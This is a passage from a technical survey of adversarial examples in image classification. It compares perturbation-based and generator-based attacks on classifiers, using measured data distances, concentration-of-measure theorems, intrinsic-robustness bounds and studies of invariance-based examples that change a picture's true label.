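The share is so small because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional disc lies close to its rim. A ball extends a full distance ε off the manifold only directly above its centre. At a distance t along the manifold, it covers the perpendicular disc only out to a radius of √(ε² − t²). With ε = 1 and codimension 500, the ball contains about 53% of the disc at t = 0.05, 8% at t = 0.1 and practically none at t = 0.5. A related bound in the same paper implies that covering the whole tube in this example would take at least 64,000 training points.

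Yet the grid of 450 training points is fine enough that every point on the squares themselves is within 1 of a training point of the same class. An ideal generator would produce only points on the squares, so every error it found would be within reach at any codimension, provided the classifier labelled the training points correctly. Theorem 5 matters more for synthesised pictures that lie slightly off the manifold, either because the generator is imperfect or because the attack adds a pixel perturbation to its output.

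The manifold is hard to cover because of its own dimension, k. For every point in a k-dimensional cube of side 20 to be within distance 1 of a sample, a grid needs about (10√k)ᵏ samples, which is 200 for k = 2 and 10¹⁵ for k = 10. If natural photographs vary in even ten independent ways over a comparable range, no test set comes close to covering them.

### Distances between real pictures

Nobody knows the dimension or size of the manifold of natural photographs, so the bound can't be calculated for them. Distances between actual pictures are easier to obtain. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test picture to the nearest training picture with a different label. On CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance was 0.220, about seven times the usual perturbation bound of 8/255 (0.031). On all four datasets they studied,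 the smallest distance was more than twice the usual bound, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. An input therefore can't lie within ε of both a test picture and a training picture with a different label. This gives some support to the assumption that a small perturbation preserves the label.

But r(x) depends on the distance to pictures with the same label, and classes can be far apart without being compact. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, make this point and measure both properties. In all five datasets they examined, some pairs of pictures from the same class were at an ℓ∞ distance of 1.0, the largest possible when brightness runs from 0 to 1. They also gave each test picture the label of the nearest training picture in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 this rule was wrong for about 82% of the test pictures, when guessing among ten classes would be wrong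 for 90%. (The column in their table is headed "accuracy", but the accompanying text describes high error rates, and the figures make sense only as errors.)

| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ bound | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture with another label | Test pictures whose nearest training picture has another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 21% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 | not measured |
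| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 82% |
| Restricted ImageNet (pictures from some of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.224 | 79% |

The first three columns come from Yang and colleagues and the last from Park and colleagues. Together they show that for 82% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, the nearest training picture has the wrong label and is at least 0.220 away, so every training picture with the right label is also at least that far away. If a generator produced one of these test pictures and the classifier got it wrong, a perturbative attack starting from the training set would need a bound of at least 0.220 to reach it.

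MNIST distances are large because most pixels in a digit are nearly black or nearly white. Shifting a stroke sideways by one pixel therefore changes some pixels by almost the full range, so the ℓ∞ distance is close to its maximum even though people barely notice the shift.

Generated pictures are not usually much closer to the training set. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) looked for copies of CIFAR-10 training pictures among about a million pictures from 16 diffusion models. It measures distance as the root mean square of the differences between corresponding pixel values in two pictures. One generated picture that the paper counts as a copy was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost all the other training pictures. Even this copy was outside the usual bounds. The ℓ∞ distance can't be smaller than the root mean square, so it was at least 0.07, more than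 twice the bound of 0.031. The ℓ2 distance is the root mean square multiplied by √3,072, so it was about 3.9, nearly eight times the bound of 0.5. A picture would need a root-mean-square distance of 0.009 or less to come within the ℓ2 bound.

Such copies are also rare. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) generated 100,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with each of four models and found between 426 and 530 near-copies per model, or about one in two hundred. Plain pictures can be close to the training set without being copies. When the 2023 paper counted any pair closer than 0.05 as a match, nearly all the matches were blue skies and green landscapes.

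These measurements cover ordinary generated pictures, not ones chosen because a classifier gets them wrong, but a search for errors has no obvious tendency to find pictures closer to the training set. If a perturbative attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier starts from real photographs and stays within the usual bounds, it should be able to reach very few of the pictures that a generator produces from scratch.

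### Whether the uncovered space contains errors

Coverage describes which inputs a perturbative attack can reach, but where the errors lie depends on the classifier. A large uncovered region is harmless if the classifier labels every input in it correctly.

The two parallel squares show that this can happen. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested them with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. It made no errors at any codimension they tried, although it had only 450 training points. An input at height h < 1 above the lower square, whose nearest grid position is a distance t to the side, is √(t² + h²) from the nearest training point on the lower square and √(t² + (2 − h)²) from the matching point on the upper square. Since h is smaller than 2 − h, the nearest training point always has the correct label, even in the 99% of the tube that the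 balls do not cover.

Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier with no errors in the tube is possible in principle. One that gives each input the label of the nearest class is enough. An input within r of its own class is at least r from every other class, so this classifier labels it correctly, apart from possible ties at exactly r. But the classifier uses the distance to every natural input of each class, and a developer has only a sample of those inputs.

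Neural networks trained on samples fall somewhere in between. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, trained a small network on the squares with PGD attacks inside balls of radius 1. They then attacked it from the centres of the grid cells, which are exactly 1 from the nearest training points. Any perturbation perpendicular to the square from one of these centres ends up outside all the training balls. The network's accuracy under attack, averaged over perturbation sizes, was 0.94 at codimension 10 and 0.87 at codimension 500. Robustness fell as the codimension rose, as the coverage argument predicts, but by far less than the upper limit on the covered share, which dropped from 29% to 0.7%. The network evidently generalised well beyond the balls, though two flat, parallel classes are an easy case and gradient attacks may have missed some errors.

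Khoury and Hadfield-Menell got better results by letting the training attack go further. They replaced the balls with Voronoi cells, each containing all the points closer to one training point than to any other. These cells extend far off the manifold and leave no gaps between them. Networks trained this way scored 0.99 at codimension 10 and 0.92 at codimension 500.

On photographs, networks generalise less well beyond the balls around their training pictures. Yang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with ten PGD steps at the usual bound of 0.031. Its accuracy was about 93% for attacks starting from training pictures and 44% for attacks starting from test pictures. Two balls of that radius can overlap only if their centres are within 0.062 of each other, and at least 82% of test pictures are more than three times that far from any training picture. Most of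 the 44% therefore came from regions that the training attacks never visited. A normally trained classifier had 0% accuracy under the same attack, so adversarial training gave some robustness outside the balls, though much less than inside them. On MNIST, with a bound of 0.1, the larger of Yang and colleagues' two networks had just under 100% accuracy around training digits and 98% around test digits.

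Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, found that this robustness fades with distance from the training data. Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers succeeded more often on test pictures that were further from their five nearest training pictures. They measured distance in a network's internal features because raw pixel distances reflect similarity poorly. They call regions that the training data covers thinly blind spots, and they interpret the synthesised pictures of Song and colleagues as examples found in such regions.

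A perturbative attack can find a blind spot without a generator if it starts from different pictures. Zhang and colleagues turned the black background of the MNIST test digits dark grey, at 0.3 on the brightness scale, and left pure white unchanged. The adversarially trained classifier still labelled 98.1% of the grey digits correctly. Starting from the original digits with a bound of 0.3, a perturbative attack succeeded on 9.7% of those the same classifier got right. Starting from the grey versions, it succeeded on 99.95%, even with the bound reduced to 0.21. Most of the errors near the grey digits must therefore lie outside the 0.3 balls around the original digits, unless the first attack missed them.

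## When errors found by synthesis imply errors near ordinary inputs

A perturbative attack that cannot reach a synthesised picture may still find a different error near an ordinary picture. Whether such an error must exist depends on how common errors are. A single misclassified picture implies nothing about others, because the classifier could be right everywhere else. But for certain known high-dimensional distributions, theorems show that if the classifier errs with some probability μ on randomly drawn inputs, most inputs are close to an error, wherever the errors lie.

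To estimate the probability μ, a tester would generate pictures from random codes and measure the fraction that the classifier gets wrong. The success rate of a synthetic attack is not an estimate of μ, because the attack searches for errors.

### Concentration of measure

The theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. If a distribution has it, then almost all the probability lies close to any set that holds at least half of it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the usual definition, which measures how much probability can stay further than ε from such a set:

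α(ε) = the largest possible value of 1 − P(A_ε), over all sets A with P(A) ≥ 1/2

Here A_ε is the set of all points within ε of A. The distribution is concentrated if α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows.

On a sphere of radius 1, the points within 0.1 of the southern hemisphere make up 55% of the surface in three dimensions and about 98.7% in 500 dimensions. In n dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator is one of n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so it is typically about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. Nearly all of the surface is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north. Of all sets that cover half the surface, a hemisphere has the smallest share of the surface within 0.1 of it, so the share for any other half is at least as large.

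### Errors in random noise

A classifier's errors usually have a probability far below one half. An isoperimetric inequality covers smaller sets, by giving the least amount that a set of a given size can grow when it is widened by ε. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the version for Gaussian noise. They take a correctly classified picture x₀ and add an independent normal random number, with standard deviation σ, to each pixel value. They assume that this leaves the true label unchanged. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier then gets wrong, and μ the probability that a noisy picture falls in E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

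P(E_ε) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ(0) = 1/2, the right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For μ below one half, this gives

median ℓ2 distance from a noisy picture to E ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The two sides of the inequality are equal when E is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. No other error set with the same probability is further from the typical noisy picture.

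A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so we can calculate its error rate under noise exactly. Let D be the distance from the clean picture x₀ to the boundary. A noisy picture crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it by more than D in the perpendicular direction. The noise in any single direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−D/σ), which gives D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and D is 0.23.

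This distance does not depend on the number of dimensions, n, but the typical length of the noise grows with n and is about σ√n. A typical noisy picture is 0.17 from the original in three dimensions and 5.54 from it in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. A linear classifier that errs on 1% of the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures must therefore have an error more than 20 times closer to the original, well inside the usual ℓ2 bound of 0.5.

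Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula described them. For each test picture from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy versions, then used PGD to look for the nearest error to the clean picture. Most of the distances were close to what the formula predicted. In one example, a network misclassified 0.1% of noisy versions of a panda picture as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, PGD found an error at 0.024.

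Adversarially trained networks fitted the formula less well. On CIFAR-10, one such network's errors were further from ordinary inputs than the formula predicts. On MNIST, adversarial training made a network more resistant to small perturbations without reducing its errors on noisy inputs.

The inequality applies only to noisy pictures. A classifier could, for example, err only on inputs more than 5.71 from the clean picture x₀. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy CIFAR-10 pictures would be that far out, and the typical noisy picture would be only about 0.17 from an error, but the clean picture would be 5.71 from the nearest one. The close fit for clean pictures is therefore an experimental finding about these networks, not a consequence of the inequality.

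Ford and colleagues found that, for five networks, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error was close to the largest the inequality allows. Adversarial training increased this distance on CIFAR-10 mainly by reducing the error rate in noise. Errors on noisy pictures are hard to remove. A network they trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of σ = 0.15 still misclassified 22.5% of test pictures with the same noise. For a picture with that error rate, the inequality implies that at least half of its noisy versions are within about 0.11 of an error.

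### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper also known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*, study a case in which the data distribution is fully known. One class is the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the other is the surface of a sphere of radius 1.3 around it. Points are spread evenly over each sphere. Their theorem concerns a classifier that gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. In n dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

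−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n

The worst case is again a single cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the average distance is at most about 0.10. Both the errors and the starting points lie on the sphere, so an ideal generator could produce either. The answer to the some-error question is therefore yes for this dataset, as long as μ is not tiny.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. They then ran a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the true label can't change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

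In a second experiment, the network's decision boundary was an ellipsoid, so Gilmer and colleagues could determine its errors directly from 500 stretch factors. The network makes no errors if every factor lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the factors were outside this range. The effects of the wrong factors largely cancel out for a typical point, and the estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰, but the network still had adversarial examples. When trained on 50 million points, the same design made no errors. Neither theorem implies that errors exist when μ is zero.

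### Rare errors that a search can find

The Gaussian inequality also works in the other direction. If the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is m, then

μ ≤ Φ(−m/σ)

With σ = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the error probability μ is at most about 3 in 10 million, so a classifier that resists perturbations well must make very few errors in noise. To use this limit, a tester has to know that no closer error exists, which a certificate on correctly classified pictures proves but a failed PGD attack does not. But if half the noisy pictures have a certified radius of 0.14, as used in some certified results on CIFAR-10, the limit on μ rises to about 8%.

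Even a very low limit on μ would not stop a synthetic attack, because the attack does not sample at random. The table uses the sphere formula in 500 dimensions to show how many random points a tester would need, on average, to hit an error, and how many steps of length 0.01 would cover the distance in a straight line.

| Share of the sphere misclassified | Greatest average distance to an error | Random points needed | Steps needed |
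|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 100 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.19 | 100,000 | 19 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.28 | 10 billion | 28 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.41 | 10²⁰ | 41 |

Reducing the error rate from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ makes random testing ten billion times slower but adds only 13 steps to the search. The step counts assume the attacker's best case, in which the gradient points straight at the error. A real attack takes longer, but Gilmer and colleagues' measurement of 0.18 shows that gradients can lead to errors that 20 million random samples miss.

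Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found the same contrast on photographs. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and measured the smallest perturbation that fooled the network on each picture. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations per picture, at up to ten times that size, and these mostly failed. A flat boundary would explain this. If the boundary is at distance D, a random perturbation of length 10D in 3,072 dimensions typically moves the picture only 10D/√3,072, or about 0.18D, towards it. The probability of crossing is about 1.5 in 100 million.

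A synthetic attack also follows gradients, so it too can find errors that would almost never appear in the generator's ordinary output. But Huang (2026) points out in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* that a given procedure may not reach a nearby failure even when one exists, so a perturbative attack may still miss errors that a theorem guarantees exist.

### Pictures from a smooth generator

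Generated pictures don't look much like noisy copies of one picture or points on a sphere. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that the data come from a generator g, whose input codes consist of d independent standard normal numbers. It also assumes that g is smooth. In the simplest case, g has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving the code by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt.

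For any classifier that gives no label to more than half of the pictures, their Theorem 1 implies

P( a picture with a different predicted label lies within η ) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp( −η²/(2L²) )

The proof applies the Gaussian inequality to the codes. For each label, the codes that get some other label make up at least half of the total, so most codes with that label are close to a code with a different one. Because the map from codes to pictures is smooth, codes that are close together produce pictures that are close together.

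Setting η = 2L gives 1 − 1.253 × 0.135, or about 0.83, so at least 83% of pictures are within 2L of one with a different predicted label. To judge whether 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures so that their average length matches that of the codes, which is at least √(d − 1). If L is 1, a change of 2L is about 20% of a typical picture's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The nearby picture with a different label also comes from the generator. Differently labeled pictures outside the generator's range may be closer still, but a second theorem in the paper limits how much closer they can be for suitably modified classifiers.

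The theorem doesn't assume any test error, because it concerns changes in the predicted label rather than mistakes. Even a perfect classifier changes its prediction where a 3 really becomes an 8. A nearby change in the predicted label proves an error only if the true label stays the same over that distance, because the classifier must then be wrong about one of the two pictures. The theorem also applies to people if they count as classifiers, so Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small perturbations can fool people, or a smooth generator with a high-dimensional code is a poor model of natural images.

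Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, a different group from the one behind the blind-spot attack, prove a version that does start from errors. They use a separate generator for each class, so the generator need not change smoothly from one class to another. Let class i make up a share pᵢ of the data, with error rate μᵢ on ordinary generated pictures and Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. Then

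share of pictures with an error within ε ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ · Φ( Φ⁻¹(μᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ ) − δ

where δ allows for a small share of codes around which the generator changes faster than Lᵢ. If the error rate is 5% in every class and ε equals Lᵢ, at least Φ(−1.64 + 1), or about 26%, of ordinary generated pictures have an error within ε (less δ).

Of these results, this one comes closest to a general yes to the some-error question, but its strength depends on ε/L. Zhang and colleagues estimated that L was about 14.5 for jeeps generated by BigGAN, which produces ImageNet-style pictures. With ε = 2, ε/L is only about 0.14. An error rate of 15% then guarantees that about 18% of pictures have an error within ε, including the 15% that are errors themselves.

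The theorem implies that there is an error near an ordinary picture, but this may not be the synthesised error. Suppose a classifier misreads strongly slanted 3s as 8s. If these make up enough of the generator's output, an attack starting from an upright 3 may reach the least slanted of them, but it would still not reach a synthesised 3 with an extreme slant.

### How much of the observed vulnerability the theorems explain

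Trained networks have errors near ordinary inputs far more often than the theorems require. Researchers measure this by comparing networks with the data's intrinsic robustness, which is the highest accuracy under attack that any classifier could have if it errs on at least a certain share of unattacked inputs. Zhang and colleagues calculated an upper limit on intrinsic robustness for two sets of generated pictures, one of digits and one of ten ImageNet classes, then trained networks on the same pictures and attacked them with PGD. They assumed an error rate of at least 1.5% for the digits and 15% for the ImageNet classes, in line with their best networks.

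| Generated pictures | ℓ2 bound | Upper limit for any such classifier | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.0 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| MNIST digits | 3.0 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1.0 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 2.0 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 3.0 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

To check whether the calculated limit was too high, Zhang and colleagues counted only nearby errors that the generator itself could produce. The networks were much more robust to these, and on the ImageNet classes they came closer to the limit. A classifier that made the same errors on the generator's output but none elsewhere would be as robust overall as the networks were in this test. Most of the gap therefore appears to come from the networks and not from a loose limit, although errors within the generator's range are difficult to find and the search may have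 missed some.

For CIFAR-10, a theorem by Fawzi and colleagues guarantees that altering a picture by at most 10% of its length is enough to change the label for a quarter of the pictures. The networks they tested needed a change of only 0.02% to 0.2%.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, studied real data without a generator. They looked for a half-space that contains a required share of the images and gains as few more as possible when widened by ε. Such a half-space represents the errors of a hypothetical classifier that is as robust as possible. On CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, they raised the estimate of intrinsic robustness from about 82% to above 93%. The best network in Bunzel's survey reached 75.28% at that bound. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main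 cause of adversarial vulnerability on the image datasets they tested, but they did not show how to train a classifier that would reach the limit.

The MNIST digits show how much the shape of the distribution matters. Data on a sphere vary equally in every direction, but MNIST digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in many others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space across one of the directions of greatest variation. It contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the half-space was 6.59. A half-space across a direction with little variation contained only 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance to it was 0.084. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. No theorem that uses only the error rate could have predicted a distance that short for MNIST.

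### When robust classifiers can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1 and suppose that some classifier resists every ℓ2 perturbation up to ε on all but a share δ of inputs. They prove that at least one class must then have a share 1 − δ of its probability inside a region whose volume is at most

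C · exp(−nε)

where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume of the region to which the classifier assigns that label. Inputs that the classifier handles robustly must lie more than ε inside this region, and in high dimensions the part that deep inside has very little volume. Shrinking a ball of radius 1 to radius 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its volume.

Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call them "localised". A robust classifier exists for localised data if the classes are also more than 2ε apart. The separation is needed because two localised classes could occupy the same small region. Yang and colleagues have a similar result, but Pal and colleagues allow a small overlap. This does not contradict the earlier theorems, which give useful bounds only for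 data spread fairly evenly over the space.

If classes are not far enough apart, even a classifier with no ordinary test errors can be vulnerable. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, considers two equally common classes and pairs their inputs so that as many pairs as possible are within the attacker's reach. If 20% of the pairs are within reach, every classifier must have an error rate of at least 10% under attack. This lower bound is zero for the CIFAR-10 pictures that Yang and colleagues measured, because pictures with different labels were separated by about seven times the usual ℓ∞ limit on perturbations.

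Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested localisation on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images, each reduced to several resolutions. They fitted a box around each class and wrote its volume as exp(−λn). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the classes became more localised as n grew. These estimates are rough because most of the pictures were flipped, rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies.

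They then put the estimates into a bound that Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved for data spread over a cube. The bound is informative only if πγ exceeds λ, where γ is the mean squared change per pixel value. Even for λ = 0.80, γ would have to exceed 0.25, which corresponds to a typical change of half the full brightness range. Successful attacks mostly needed a γ of about 10⁻⁴ or less, so the bound cannot explain them.

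Yet attacks did get easier per pixel as resolution increased. The γ needed to fool an adversarially trained network on 90% of the seed photographs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400. But because the larger pictures have 39 times as many pixels, the corresponding ℓ2 distance rose from about 1.7 to 4.6. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 bound would therefore have found the larger pictures harder to attack.

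Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Some theoretical work applies isoperimetric inequalities to the networks themselves. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) does this for networks with random weights, whose vulnerability can't come from training.

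## What happens when the norm bound is enlarged

Most synthesised pictures are farther from any suitable starting picture than the usual bounds allow, so an attacker might raise ε. In ℓ∞, with brightness running from 0 to 1, no two pictures are more than 1 apart. With ε = 1, every ball contains every picture, and r(x) ≤ ε holds for every x in A_u, provided that T has a correctly classified picture of x's class. A_p and A_u are then the same set, so the two kinds of attack can produce the same inputs.

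But once the norm bound is large enough, the starting picture's label no longer determines the label of the result. This happens well before ε reaches 1. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture uniform grey. For the toy picture (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), this takes changes of only 0.30, 0, 0.20 and 0.40. A classifier can give the grey picture only one label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy under this attack is at most 10%, and the usual scoring counts the attack as successful at least 90% of the time. Yet nobody would call the grey picture a digit, so it lies outside O and is not an adversarial example.

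With real pictures, the usual scoring becomes impossible to satisfy at smaller bounds. The closest CIFAR-10 test and training pictures with different labels are 0.220 apart, so the picture halfway between them is 0.11 from each. At ε = 0.11, the scoring requires both labels for that halfway picture, but a classifier can give only one. Yet most test pictures are still farther than 0.11 from every training picture.

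### Raising ε until PGD matches synthesis

Song and colleagues tried a larger ε against two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong. The certificates covered perturbations of up to 0.1. They ran PGD for 100 steps and raised ε until PGD succeeded about as often as their synthetic attack. They then showed workers an adversarial picture beside a random unmodified one from the dataset and asked which was adversarial, a choice that guessing would get right 50% of the time.

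| Classifier | PGD bound | PGD success | Synthesis success | Workers identified the PGD picture | Workers identified the synthesised picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 0.31 | 86.0% | 86.6% | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 0.20 | 83.5% | 88.8% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The synthesised pictures were harder to spot than the PGD pictures, but workers still did much better than chance. If workers recognise a share p of the adversarial pictures and guess on the rest, they score p + (1 − p)/2. Under this assumption, they recognised about 86% and 75% of the PGD pictures, and 54% and 56% of the synthesised ones. Song and colleagues expected the gap to grow as generators improved.

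The two success rates are not quite comparable, because Song and colleagues report a vote on the labels of the synthesised pictures but not on those of the PGD pictures. The detection test does not measure whether a picture kept its label, since people can notice that someone has altered a 3 and still read it as a 3. If they do, the classifier has still made an error, though an attacker who needs to avoid suspicion would prefer the synthesised picture.

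### When the true label changes inside the ball

An attacker can also use a large ball to change what people see while the classifier's answer stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. It starts from a correctly classified picture x and is a picture x* with

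‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x*) = f(x) and o(x*) ≠ o(x)

where x* must also have a recognisable label of its own. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, and the classifier continues to answer "3".

Such a picture belongs to A_u because the classifier gets it wrong. But x can't be its starting picture in A_p, which requires the true label to stay the same. PGD would not report it either, since PGD searches for a change in the classifier's answer, so the usual scoring would count the attack as a failure.

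To make these pictures automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST test digit and searched for a similar-looking training digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and resizing to align the two. For the ℓ∞ version, they then moved each pixel of the original towards the other digit by at most ε. One member of the team also edited 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the bound. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. An attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original.

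| Method | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

No unmodified digit changed label. Song and colleagues used the same bound of 0.3 for the pixel term in their MNIST attack, assuming that it preserved the label. These results show that the assumption can fail, but not how often it fails for PGD, which is designed to change the classifier's answer rather than a person's.

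Adversarial training makes this problem worse because it penalises the classifier for any change of answer inside the ball, including changes that people would make. On automatically generated examples at ε = 0.4 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 51% of the time. A defence called Binary-ABS agreed with them only 8% of the time, although its accuracy under attack at the same bound was 60% by the usual scoring. When Tramèr and colleagues trained their own networks, larger training bounds led to lower agreement with people. Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

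Certificates don't prevent these errors. One defence was proven to keep the original, correct answer for at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically made pictures, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time, and on the hand-edited pictures its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but a change of up to 0.4 can be large enough to make the original label wrong.

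Choosing ε more carefully does not fully solve the problem. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different recognisable label. If a picture with the same label as x is further away than ε*(x), any ball around x large enough to include it also contains a picture with a different label. MNIST has many such cases, because a harmless one-pixel shift can move a digit much further in ℓ∞ than the 0.4 that usually suffices for a label-changing hand edit.

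A better measure of distance would have to put every picture of x's class closer to x than any picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With the measure, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any picture, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier would supply the measure, with distance 0 between pictures of the same class and 1 between pictures of different classes.

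In practice, researchers limit the distortion by checking the images. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) sets its largest distortion at the point where the images confuse people or an adversarially trained network falls below 25% accuracy, whichever comes first. Training against both kinds of error is harder. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method at the time improved resistance to invariance-based examples while preserving resistance to ordinary perturbations.

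### Label changes at the standard bound

MNIST bounds are unusually large, but a picture's correct label can also change at the standard CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled all 2,629 attacked test pictures that it misclassified. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the pictures no longer fitted their labels.

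For 39% of those 727 pictures, most of the people chose the classifier's label over the original one. The attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, so the classifier's answer was arguably right. Many of the other pictures showed no clear object. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, assuming they correctly label every picture that the classifier does. The estimate relies on only three people, all from the research team, and some of the tiny pictures were hard to label even before the attack.

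An attack can make a picture look like a frog to people without bringing it close to any particular photograph of a frog. Such changes had seemed unlikely because real pictures with different labels are far apart.

These label changes are partly due to the classifier's robustness. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially trained networks to find perturbations with an ℓ2 size of at most 30 that disrupted what people saw or changed it to a chosen category. Random perturbations of that size had no such effect. As Bartoldson and colleagues note, the same work found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so an attacker can use a robust classifier to generate images.

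### Drawing with an adversarially trained classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generate pictures with PGD and no generative network. They begin by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the real pictures of a class y, using the average picture and the way the pixel values vary together. A random draw x₀ from this distribution has roughly the colours and layout of the class but no clear object. PGD then looks for

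x = the picture within ℓ2 distance ε of x₀ that minimises L(x, y)

where y is the label the picture should have, so each step lowers the loss instead of raising it.

The method works because adversarial training changes the classifier's gradient. An ordinary classifier may rely on faint patterns that people do not notice, so the fastest way to raise its score for "dog" is to add such patterns. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes the resulting changes as imperceptible and meaningless. Adversarial training penalises a classifier whose answer depends on changes that small, so PGD has to make larger changes to raise a robust classifier's score for "dog". These changes tend to add features that people also associate with dogs, such as ears or fur.

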